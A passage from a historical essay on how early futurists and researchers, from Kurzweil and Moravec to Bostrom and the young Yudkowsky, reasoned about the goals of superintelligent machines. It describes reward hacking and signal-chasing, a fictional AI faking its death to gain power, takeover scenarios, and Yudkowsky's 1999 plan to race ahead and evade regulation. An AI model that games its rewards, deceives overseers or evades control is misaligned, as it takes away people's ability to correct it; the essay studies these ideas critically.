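Encouraging good values in society does not explain how a machine would acquire them. The programmers in Wiener's war game example presumably valued their own cities but still left them out of the scoring. Kurzweil would probably have replied that the first strong AI would copy the workings of the human brain and grow up in human society. That would make shared values more likely but would not guarantee them, since people with human brains and upbringings have started many wars. The 2005 book reaches level 2 because Kurzweil stated that the machines' values mattered and referred readers to someone else for the difficulties.

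By the time of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), alignment had become a field of research, and Kurzweil used its terms. He distinguished teaching a machine the wrong goal from teaching it the right goal but having it learn undesirable ways of pursuing it, and he described several techniques researchers had proposed. The book reaches level 3 through his own explanation and level 4 through other people's methods. He remained optimistic and still expected people to merge with AI.

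### Fighting over the machines, or giving them up

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to evolve artificial brains on special hardware in the 1990s, accepted much the same forecast and found it terrifying. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with trillions of times human ability. Cosmists would want to build them as a kind of religious duty, while Terrans would want to prevent this whatever the consequences. De Garis expected a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions of people, and on balance he sided with the Cosmists.

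De Garis expected a war because nobody could guarantee how an artilect would treat people. Its circuits would be too complex to predict, and it might come to regard humans as pests. This argument reaches level 3. It also implies that a reliable way to set an artilect's goals would remove the Terrans' main reason to fight. De Garis thought no such way existed, so he wrote about the politics of the conflict instead.

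The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop much earlier. He had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, and then read Moravec's *Robot*. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products could copy themselves. This meant a small group or a single accident could do enormous harm. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research, with inspections like those for biological weapons. He also doubted that a person who had moved into a machine would still be human, and rejected the idea that robots would be our children.

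Joy took the danger more seriously than anyone else in this group, but he said little about the machines' goals because his main concern was self-copying. A germ or a tiny replicating robot can destroy a great deal without wanting anything, so if copying is the main problem, the solution is to prevent the first copy. Joy's essay therefore stays at level 1.

Like Drexler, Kurzweil objected to a general ban because it would need a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground. He added that it would deprive people of cures and wealth. He supported narrower bans, such as one on machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and heavy spending on defences. His favourite precedent was the computer virus, which copies itself but had not destroyed the internet.

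The precedent works for threats that first appear in small versions, because engineers can study one outbreak and prepare for the next. It works much less well for a machine more intelligent than the engineers, as Kurzweil's admission about strong AI implies. Joy and Kurzweil argued about whether to build the technology and how to defend against it. They did not mention that somebody would have to decide what the machines were for.

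### Does merging settle what the machine part wants?

Kurzweil's more basic reason for optimism was that he expected humans to merge with machines. He predicted that tiny devices in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers, that the artificial part of each person's thinking would grow, and that the superhuman minds of 2045 would be people. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would lead to something similar, but he had more reservations.

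Moravec gave the best argument that a person could become a machine and remain the same person. As a schoolboy, he had suggested replacing a brain's cells one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. If each part behaves exactly like the cell it replaces, the person will go on wanting what she wanted before, and no single replacement seems to end her life. The argument is strong as long as the parts do the same job, but the purpose of replacing them is to think better, and the argument does not cover parts that do something new.

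Suppose the artificial part of someone's mind starts out equal to the biological part and doubles in power every year. After 20 years it is about a million times as powerful, and after 30 years about a billion times. By then, almost all her plans begin in the artificial part. If that part pursues her wishes, someone has solved the original problem of making a machine work out what a person wants and stick to it. If it pursues something else, the problem remains, now inside her head, and she may experience the machine's aims as her own. Minsky's objection applies here too, since her wishes conflicted before she had any implants, and the artificial part has to favour some over others.

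One real advantage of merging is that it could be gradual. A person who adds a small memory aid and finds herself behaving oddly can have it removed, and her friends can tell her that she has changed. Each step begins with a mind that has human values and can judge the next step by them. This is much better than starting from an empty machine, as long as the steps are small and reversible.

Kurzweil's argument also requires merger to come first, or at least to keep up with the development of separate machines, because it gives no reason to expect safety from a superhuman machine that nobody has merged with. Separate machines can be built without brain surgery, and a company that wants a better engineer will not necessarily want a system that includes a person. Computers that could write, reason and program arrived well before any implant that let people think with them.

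### Would any successor do?

Moravec was willing to hand the future to machines that had never been people, so he did not need humans to merge with machines. He told Platt that robots would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

Human children resemble their parents for reasons unrelated to good parenting. They inherit a brain that feels pain, gets bored and becomes attached to other people, and then spend nearly twenty years among humans. They also rarely kill their parents. A robot has only what its designers put in or what it learns, which may be very little. Moravec himself expected a first-generation robot to have "the personality of a washing machine".

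Moravec replied that the later robots would learn everything from people. He told Platt that their goals would be "imitations of ours", and in *Robot* he described the machines as sharing human goals and values. If they did, he had a decent case, since a being that loved music, asked questions and cared about others might well deserve to inherit the universe, whatever it was made of. But this argument only defends succession by machines with goals like these. Hardly anyone would call a superintelligence a worthy successor if its only aim were to fill the solar system with paid tax returns, even though humanity had created it and it carried on a part of human culture. Moravec's corporate laws make this example less far-fetched than it sounds.

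Moravec might have answered that competition would weed out such a machine, or that a superintelligence would outgrow such a silly aim. Later writers argued at length that goals need not improve with intelligence. In his own account, selection favours whatever helps a being survive and spread, which gives no reason to expect better character from the tax machine's rivals. Competition among the asteroids may favour patience and honesty between equals, but it is hard to see how it would favour a fondness for music.

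Moravec wanted culture to outlive people and was willing to accept a great deal of danger for it, so he had more reason than most to care which parts of that culture the machines would keep. He designed a way to write human laws into machines on Earth, but left the beings who would inherit everything else free to rewrite those laws.

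## How did the Extropians and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky reason about machine goals?

During the 1990s, people who took Vinge's singularity seriously argued about it on the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991. The Extropians were a mainly American group who hoped to use technology to escape ageing, death and other human limits. Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) explains that their name plays on "entropy", the natural tendency towards decay. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls the list the birthplace of today's transhumanist futurism. Its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who had left high school to teach himself.

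In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible, and he argued that giving it goals would be a mistake. He later became known for warning that it could kill everyone. Much of the list's archive survives, so readers can follow what he wrote and how people replied, sometimes hour by hour.

### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky came across Vinge's idea in a library copy of *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading that human history would reach a point where extrapolation broke down, and immediately deciding that this would be his life's work.

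A few months later, at 17, he wrote "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to the list on 18 November, promising to emphasize "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

These claims do not fit together well, because if life after the singularity is unknowable, nobody can know that it is worth hurrying towards. Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect a good result, and over the next two years he settled on the idea that a superintelligence would know better than people what was good. In 1996 he was at most at level 1 on the scale, since he expected greater minds to take over the future but saw no point in discussing what they would want.

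### Hanson's symposium on Vinge

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test any one claim. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and anyone could then join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, who had each written about machine goals or control, were invited, but none sent a comment.

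Much of the argument was about speed. Hanson pointed out that people make the easiest improvements first, so becoming cleverer may get harder as fast as the engineer gets better at it. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable without making chips improve any faster. Max More, a leading Extropian, thought a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

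The other main dispute was over Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity. Bostrom and Hanson called this a "mental block", and Sandberg compared it to ending a discussion with "It is the Will of God". Bostrom added that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could foresee the effects of trying.

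Only Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed in any detail how a superintelligence would get its goals. Three others touched on the subject. The novelist David Brin asked whether people could design successors that thought of themselves as human. Alexander Chislenko, who was designing an economy of independent software agents, wanted "sophisticated balancing mechanisms and safeguards" among minds with different goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily want to dominate people, and remarked that Richard Feynman never ran for president. The other eight mentioned goals only in an aside or a joke, if at all. None of the fifteen list posts that appear alongside the comments discusses how anyone would give a machine its goals.

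Hanson's format partly explains this. He had asked for comments on Vinge's concept, and he steered the list discussion back to it when people strayed. Vinge had written mostly about pace and unknowability, so people addressed those subjects. The count is fair evidence of what readers found disputable in Vinge's work, but weaker evidence that they did not care about goals.

### Bostrom's park benches

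Bostrom's comment is much closer than the others to what alignment researchers later believed. He argued that people would create the first superintelligences and so should be able to influence these machines' values. Those values would then determine what the world looked like, because a superintelligence would have the technology to rearrange it. He imagined the future as a set of tracks, each leading to the state of the world that maximized one particular value. Anyone who wanted to predict the outcome should therefore find out what the makers of the first superintelligence would value.

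He also rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier purpose. He wrote that human minds might tend to do this, but a superintelligence need not have a human mind. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, "except that it is hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" it. This is an early statement of what he later named the orthogonality thesis.

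Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. He underestimated how easy such a mistake would be. A town council could fill the universe with park benches without meaning to, by asking a powerful machine for as many benches as possible. Wiener and Minsky had already described this kind of mistake. Bostrom stated clearly that goals decide the outcome but did not explain why they are hard to set, so his comment reaches level 2.

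Bostrom's other early work gave more space to prediction. In "Predictions from Philosophy?" (1997), he proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at forecasting. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998), he estimated the computing power of the brain and argued that machines would surpass people within the first third of the 21st century. Like most of the writers before him, he wrote more about when the machines would arrive than about what goals they would have, though he already understood why their goals mattered.

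### An AI without goals

In his comment, Yudkowsky took almost the opposite position. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that he did not know whether it would upgrade people or take them apart for their atoms. He thought that if it did exterminate humanity, its reasons would be so compelling that anyone clever enough to understand them would agree.

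He then gave a technical reason for not putting goals into an AI. A machine that keeps rewriting itself may change the meaning of the symbols in which its makers wrote a goal. An order to serve humans would not protect them if "humans" could come to mean robots, or "serve" to mean exterminate. Good had proposed this aim in 1959 without considering that its meaning might change.

Yudkowsky's alternative was an "interim goal system". The AI would begin with no fixed goals and would work out by reasoning what was worth doing. If its reasoning went wrong, it would no longer have a reason to pursue its goals and would stop, whereas an AI with imposed goals would carry on. This safeguard would work for errors that left the AI with no conclusion, but faulty reasoning often leads to a confident wrong conclusion, which the AI would continue to act on.

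Yudkowsky (1998) developed the argument in *Singularity Analysis*, a longer response to the symposium. He maintained that truths are more stable than lies in a growing mind and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He argued that an AI could lose any arbitrary goal each time it redesigned itself, and that a lost goal would not return. He thought there was an 85% chance that rational goals were certain to win at some level of intelligence, at least for the kinds of AI that people could design.

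This did not make him confident that people would survive. He thought their fate depended mainly on whether a superintelligence needed atoms or cared about efficiency, and on whether it considered humans valuable.

| Needs atoms or efficiency? | Values humans? | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | They die |
| Yes | Yes | They become superintelligent or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
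| No | Yes | It upgrades them by force, or lets them live in a simulated world until they outgrow it |
| No | No | They get the computing capacity they want, or it leaves them alone |

Yudkowsky saw "excellent arguments" for both answers to each question, and said the arguments changed every month. He concluded that he had no idea what would happen and did not need one.

This work reaches level 3 on the scale because Yudkowsky explained why a goal that people had chosen might not last. He went further into the problem than Bostrom but drew a more dangerous conclusion. Later readers were less likely to see the disagreement because a reprint of the symposium in *The Transhumanist Reader*, catalogued under Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), has eight contributors, including Bostrom but not Yudkowsky.

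### Two machines with one difference

Bostrom and Yudkowsky returned to the question on the list in a thread called "Posthuman mind control". On 25 February 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) praised Bostrom for imagining reasonably alien AIs and offered to set aside whether morality was objective. He wrote that either way, he could build an AI that ran without initial goals, and that the simplest design would leave them out.

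Early the next morning, in *Comparative AI disasters* (1999), Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine two AIs, one designed by Bostrom and one by himself, that differed in only one respect. Bostrom's would start with the goal of maximising joy, and nothing in it would check whether that goal was justified. Yudkowsky's would have an interim goal system. In a summary posted half an hour later, he argued that a designer who thinks of goals as arbitrary will simply graft them on, and they will break off again. He thought a designer should instead connect a goal to everything else the AI knows: "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates."

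This is good engineering. When thousands of an AI's other beliefs depend on its goal and explain it, the AI can use them to reconstruct the goal after a fault, which it couldn't do if the goal were recorded in only one place. But the method would protect a goal of maximising joy or park benches just as well.

It also gives no reason to think that Bostrom's machine would give up joy after thinking about it. If the machine considered replacing joy with some more rational goal, it would judge the change by how much joy would result, and would probably decide against it. A machine gives up a goal for lack of justification only if somebody has built it to require one. Yudkowsky had built that requirement into his own design and then treated it as a feature of any intelligent mind.

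### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

Yudkowsky's argument for building a superintelligence in the first place motivated the design. He spread the argument over several texts and changed it as he went, but in outline it was as follows.

1. Either some goals really have value, or none do.
2. If none do, nothing anyone does matters, so a person deciding what to do can ignore that possibility.
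3. If some do, then which ones have value is a question of fact.
4. A superintelligence would be better than people at discovering facts, including this one.
5. Once it had discovered what was valuable, it would act accordingly.
6. So people should build one quickly, and should not give it goals of their own.

On 11 January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that if he knew, he would not be building superintelligences to find out. The next day, he suggested defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. He hoped that all superintelligences would make the same choices, or at least that they would all rule some out. But this definition makes the fifth step trivially true. If a superintelligence turned the Earth into park benches, that would be right because a superintelligence had chosen it.

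The argument would appeal to someone in a hurry, because it required no knowledge of the character of humanity's successors. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors", much as Moravec had. In January 1999, when another member suggested that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, Yudkowsky answered that he would side with the AIs if things were really that bad, although he warned that an insane AI might be randomly destructive.

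Dan Fabulich, posting from a Yale address on 24 March, found a gap in the first step. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he pointed out that a goal might have real value, but only to the agent who holds it. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, it might be correct to value the result while he was also correct to hate it. In that case, he argued, he should not support building the AI.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *p* be the probability that some goals have value for everyone, and suppose that building the AI would then bring a gain of *G*. Let *q* be the probability that value is relative to each agent, as Fabulich suggested, and suppose that building the AI would then cost him *L*. If neither is true, nothing matters and the result is zero. The expected value of building it, for Fabulich, is

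*pG* − *qL*

Yudkowsky's first step assumes that *q* is zero. Building the AI is then worthwhile however small *p* is, so he did not need to be at all sure that objective morality existed. But if *q* is 0.5, *p* is 0.1 and the gain and the loss are the same size, the expected value is −0.4*G*. Anyone who takes Fabulich's possibility seriously has to estimate *p* and *q* and ask what the AI would do to them.

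Yudkowsky replied about six and a half hours later that his published account was out of date and that he had separated interim goals from objective morality. He said the AI would only assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. That concession undermines most of the argument, because if a choice is correct only to the AI, Fabulich has no reason to want the AI to make it. The AI also can't recognise the correct option just by assuming that one exists. A chess player can look for the correct move because the rules define winning. An AI would need a similar standard, which would serve as a goal.

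Fabulich's objection is sound, but the argument has a worse weakness in its fifth step. That step fails even if moral facts exist and a superintelligence can discover them, because knowing what is right does not make a machine act on it. The machine might learn every moral truth the way it learns the population of Peru, as a fact that might be useful. People easily miss this gap between knowing what is right and doing it because they usually have other wishes that connect the two, such as wanting to be fair or to think well of themselves. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some pull towards it. If so, a machine without that pull would not be making moral judgements in their sense, but it could still predict perfectly which judgements people would make, and ignore them.

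A designer could close the gap by building the AI to do whatever it found to be right. But that is itself a goal, which the designer would have to define well enough for the machine to use. Yudkowsky's argument was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

Others on the list objected more bluntly. In March 1999, one wrote that he would rather have no singularity than one that placed him at the mercy of "posthuman Gods". Yudkowsky answered some of his critics on 25 March, saying he expected enough superintelligence to lead people to the same truth whatever ideas they had started with. But he also mentioned the possibility that even very advanced minds would be "sensitive to the initial conditions", which he left for everyone else to weigh. The case for working on a machine's goals before anyone builds it rests largely on that possibility.

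People usually proposed Asimov's laws as the alternative. When a member complained in July 1999 about a flatmate who thought the laws were all that anyone needed, Yudkowsky directed him to the interim goal system. In November, Fabulich told another member that Yudkowsky's case against the laws had convinced him. Ross Finlayson still thought them "well-founded" and saw no reason not to build them into machines. Yudkowsky had good arguments against such rules, but they did not show that a machine was safer with no human goals at all. Few people on either side proposed spending years finding out how to give machines better goals.

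### Racing against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's sense of urgency came largely from nanotechnology, which Drexler had made famous. He expected people to build tiny machines that could rearrange matter, and then to use them in a war that might destroy all life on Earth. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) laid out his plan to finish a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to improve itself, before that happened. His deadline was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

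Under the plan, volunteers would develop the core of the AI as free, open-source software. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and an industry would grow up around it. At the end, somebody would run what Yudkowsky called the Last Program on a rented supercomputer. The seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to oppose AI regulation and to evade it if it passed, by moving to Australia or China if necessary.

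He hoped this would happen too quickly for anybody to interfere. In August 1999, Yudkowsky imagined one planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, and wrote that it would be over before anyone had time to panic. In the preface to *The Singularitarian Principles*, he predicted a "madhouse" if it happened slowly and in public. A fast transition would leave nobody time to notice that the AI was going wrong, but he thought people were in no position to judge it anyway.

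The race makes sense only if the AI is less dangerous than the war. Yudkowsky had no good way to compare them, because he had said he could not predict what a superintelligence would do. In December 1999, he told the list that what came after was unknown but "probably better than sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up". Good had begun his 1965 paper with a similar claim about survival, and he too had offered little to support it. The subscriber who feared posthuman gods made the best reply. He thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, because nanotechnology was fairly stupid technology in the hands of fairly stupid people, while superintelligence would not be stupid or in the hands of stupid people.

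The plan also proposed a non-profit called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky discussed the idea with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in May 2000, and founded the Singularity Institute that July. Burden and colleagues describe its mission as building safe advanced AI, but the plan emphasises paying for a prototype, supporting the open-source programmers and funding the final project. After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, because a small private team might now be able to build the seed AI. He said the main reason for the change was a better understanding of seed AI, and did not mention the AI's goals. This suggests that the institute, which later did more than any other organisation to publicise the dangers of superintelligence, began as an attempt to build one sooner.

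### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all, so nobody had a legitimate reason to oppose him. Then it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. They would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their wish, and he hated the thought of people fighting over the singularity. He therefore began to design a fallback in case life was meaningless. This forced him to think technically about how to give a machine a goal, which he had spent years finding reasons not to do. By 2001 he had still not admitted to any important mistake, but he had an alternative to retreat to.

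This is a believable account of how people give up a cherished theory, but he told it years later to teach readers about rationality, and the documents from the time differ from it in several ways.

In his 2008 account, Yudkowsky had the decisive thought in 2000. But Fabulich had put nearly the same objection to him in March 1999, with the same example of an AI that kills people who would rather live. The 2008 Yudkowsky remembered his opponents on the list mainly for bad arguments, and he had taken his success in refuting them as support for his own view. Some of their arguments were bad, but Fabulich's was not. Yudkowsky may have forgotten it, or it may have influenced his thinking over the next year without his noticing.

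The change was also more gradual than a single discordant thought suggests. In his reply to Fabulich, he had already separated the design of an AI from the existence of objective morality, and a day later he mentioned that the starting conditions might matter. He did not yet conclude that people would have to choose those conditions carefully.

His later descriptions also make the old theory sound more benign than it was. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. In 1998 he had expected them to do what was right, which he thought might include killing everyone. In *Singularity Analysis* he had even criticised himself for having said that superintelligences would be ethical when he hadn't "the faintest idea" what the word meant. "Inevitable benevolence" probably fits what he believed in 1996 or 1997 better than what he believed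 just before he changed his mind.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

In 2001 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which in a later edition runs to about 280 pages, including a 46-page glossary. Good had given the subject half a page in 1965. Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, benevolent and beneficial to humanity. He expected that the first AI to improve itself past human level would have the potential for "nearly absolute physical power over our world" (quoted in Burden and colleagues), so people might get only one attempt at making it Friendly.

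Yudkowsky kept the idea that an AI should be able to revise its goals, but changed the basis for revising them. In 1998 the AI was to find the right goals by pure reasoning. In 2001 its main goal was to become more Friendly, and it would treat what its programmers told it as evidence about what Friendliness was. The programmers' first description would be a guess that the AI could improve on, and their corrections would be further evidence.

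Suppose the AI is considering two ideas of what its programmers are getting at. One is that it should make people report being happy, and the other is that it should help them get what they really want. It gives the first idea a probability of 80% and the second 20%. It then proposes to put a drug in the water supply that makes everyone report being happy, and a programmer objects. The AI reckons that she would object 90% of the time if the second idea were right, and only 10% of the time if the first were. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second idea is now

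(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

This AI has learned something from the programmer that gives it a reason not to tamper with the water. An AI with the fixed goal of getting people to say they are happy would have treated her as an obstacle.

Yudkowsky applied related ideas to several other problems. An AI might pursue the signal that marks success instead of success itself, as the parasitic rule in EURISKO had done. It might also start to pursue a means for its own sake. For example, a machine meant to keep people healthy might end up hoarding medical records. He proposed to prevent the second problem by making the value of every lesser goal depend on its expected contribution to the main one. He also wanted the AI to consider where its goals had come from. If a programmer typed "do harm" when she meant "do no harm", an AI that understood how she came to write the instruction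 would treat it as a mistake.

This takes him to level 4, with a far more detailed method than Good sketched in 1982. It also answers his earlier worry about imposed goals, because an AI that treats its instructions as an attempt to describe something has a reason to repair them when they become garbled.

The method still depends on the AI starting with roughly the right idea of how its programmers' words relate to Friendliness. If it thinks that people object to good plans as often as to bad ones, it will learn nothing from their objections. Corrections also work only while the AI is unsure of its goal. If it were 99.99% sure that it should make people report being happy, the same objection would raise the probability of the alternative from 0.01% to about 0.09%, and the AI would still put the drug in the water. The programmers would also be teaching the AI their own idea of what is good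 for everyone else.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that *Creating Friendly AI* made a fundamental error by not recognising the importance of the political process in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky (2003) answered his critique on two mailing lists. *Creating Friendly AI* did discuss policy, and recommended selective support for safer projects over giving up the technology. But Yudkowsky doubted that Congress could pass useful regulations, and two years earlier he had been planning how to evade them.

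The people who already cared about the subject were enthusiastic. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, called the work "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler wrote that the institute was starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in people's idea of the future. Both men had long expected very powerful machines, so their praise is weak evidence of what an ordinary AI researcher would have thought of it. Drexler's praise is still notable because he had warned in 1986 about machines that would give people exactly what they asked for, and fifteen years later he thought hardly anyone had begun to work on the problem.

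Yudkowsky later declared most of what he had written before 2002 obsolete, and was unsure about his writing from 2002 and 2003. He told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". That includes *Creating Friendly AI* and the essays in which he had argued against giving an AI any goals at all.

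## Why did the problem get so little attention, and was that a mistake?

*Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long attempt to work out what a machine that takes control should aim at, appeared fifty years after Turing predicted that machines would take control. Several people noticed the problem in between, but most gave it only a paragraph or a page. The first question, before why they wrote so little, is whether this looks like neglect only in hindsight.

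### Is "neglect" a fair word?

One objection is that calling this neglect means judging old texts by a later vocabulary, since nobody in 1965 wrote about "alignment". But that vocabulary can also make old texts look better than they are. lukeprog labels Jack Williamson's 1947 story about overprotective robots a case of "perverse instantiation", a term from Bostrom's then-forthcoming book. He finds a "treacherous turn", another of Bostrom's terms, in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a computer worm fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Ryan did write that plot, but the label makes it sound like a contribution to a line of research that did not yet exist.

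The early authors could describe the problem without today's vocabulary. Wiener explained in ordinary English how a machine could win a war game on points and lose the country. It is also fair to judge the early authors by their own statements. Good called the subject urgent in 1965 and later hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but they had not. By that standard, the subject got too little attention, and Good himself gave it too little.

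A better version of the hindsight objection is that people in the 1960s had more pressing worries, such as nuclear war. This excuses the many writers who said nothing about superhuman machines, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who wrote that such machines might determine whether humanity survives and then changed the subject.

Defenders of the early literature can also point to the people who did see the danger. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, gives a typical list: Samuel Butler in 1863, the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920, Turing in 1951, Wiener in 1960, and Good a few years later. They deserve credit, but such a list leaves out everyone who wrote about intelligent machines without mentioning danger. lukeprog's longer timeline has only 13 dated entries for the 130 years up to 1993, about one per decade. Four of them are mainly about fiction and three are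 about Good. He called the timeline incomplete and included only new ideas, leaving out people who repeated an old warning, so it doesn't show how common the concern was.

Judging how much attention the problem got requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its foresight. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) analysed three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. Fear of losing control already appeared in the 1980s, but the share of AI articles expressing it later more than tripled. Some of the data are sparse, and journalists may worry about different things from researchers. A 1972 poll covers researchers.

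### What computer scientists thought in 1972

Donald Michie was a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park and later led AI research at the University of Edinburgh. In a *Nature* article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), he reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

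Michie did not say how many people answered that question. If all 67 did, about 33 saw more than a negligible risk, but if only 40 did, about 20 did, or 30% of the whole sample. He also did not explain what "substantial" meant. In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts complains that the article says little about the method and leaves it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Archives largely settle whether he did. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, the historian Rosamund Powell (2023) shows that Michie gave the same questions to a small conference in June 1972 before distributing them more widely.

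Even on a cautious reading of the survey, many computer scientists thought the danger was real. But they only had to choose an answer to a question about whether machines would take over, not about what goals the machines would have. Most respondents also expected success in AI to enrich human culture.

The conference is stronger evidence, because people travelled to it. Ten men, nearly all from AI research and the computer industry, met for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como as guests of the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy was one of them. Margaret Boden wrote in a 2016 book that he refused to go because it was too early to speculate, but Powell found this to be wrong. The papers Michie selected for the meeting included Good's 1965 monograph, which has half a page on danger and control. Powell lists Wiener's 1960 paper, which explained why goals are hard to state, among the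 relevant works Michie could have used but did not.

The group listed several risks. People might lose control of systems too complex to understand, "autonomous urban control networks" might disregard human values, dictators might use the machines, and countries might compete ruthlessly to build them. In his article, Michie described possible countermeasures: auditing procedures for programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. All of these would help people understand or check a machine, but not decide what it should aim at.

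The conference is another exception to Bostrom's claim that the pioneers of AI gave "no lip service" to safety. The group may have given safety only lip service, though, since its signed conclusion was that the field needed more time to develop, and that conclusion committed nobody to further work.

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous", and blames threats to funding and the researchers' faith in their own technology. That seems too harsh on McCarthy, who had a coherent argument for waiting. He thought human-level AI might be five years away or five hundred, and that people would know much more about the consequences once they understood AI well enough to build it. He had noticed that if a designer rewarded a machine by pressing a button, controlling the designer might be easier for the machine than doing what he wanted, but he considered such systems too primitive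 to be dangerous yet. But waiting is a poor plan if human-level AI may be only five years away. Primitive systems are also a good place to study how a machine cheats to get its reward, because they can do little harm.

### Why AI researchers left the subject alone

*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a common explanation for the neglect. When AI failed to meet expectations in the 1970s and 1980s, funding fell, and researchers concluded that autonomous machines were far off and their dangers could wait. If that is right, researchers should have paid most attention to safety when they were most optimistic. The table compares Bostrom's account of the field's ups and downs with the dates of the main discussions.

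| Period | State of AI research | Discussions of machine goals or control |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to mid-1970s | Optimism | Good in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970; Wiener in 1960 and 1964; the Serbelloni conference in 1972 |
| Mid-1970s to about 1980 | First "AI winter" | Ryan's novel in 1977; an interview with Ed Fredkin in 1979 |
| Early to late 1980s | Boom in programs that imitated human experts | Good in 1982; Minsky in 1984; Solomonoff in 1985; Drexler in 1986 |
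| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Second "AI winter" | Moravec in 1988 and 1993; Vinge in 1993 |

Little seems to have been written about the problem during the first AI winter, which supports the explanation, but Moravec and Vinge published during or just after the second. The early optimists are harder to explain. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes Herbert Simon's announcement in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He and his colleagues had the best reason to treat safety as urgent, but most of the warnings from those years came from Good and Wiener, who were not among the founders of AI.

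By 1972, researchers had become more cautious about predicting when human-level AI would arrive. They were roughly divided between expecting it in 20 years, in 50 years, and later still. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proved wrong. The belief that human-level AI was far off may therefore explain much of the silence about alignment from about 1970 onwards, but it can't explain the earlier silence in the 1950s and 1960s.

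The AI winters probably affected the subject through funding as well as beliefs. In 1971, Michie planned a conference on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher" that would deal only with threats. By the time it met, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda included benefits. Meanwhile, the mathematician James Lighthill had been writing a report on AI for the British government, and Michie knew it would direct money away from his robots. Powell suggests that this may have influenced the change. This is plausible, because a scientist defending his field's funding has a reason not to dwell on how that field might lead to disaster.

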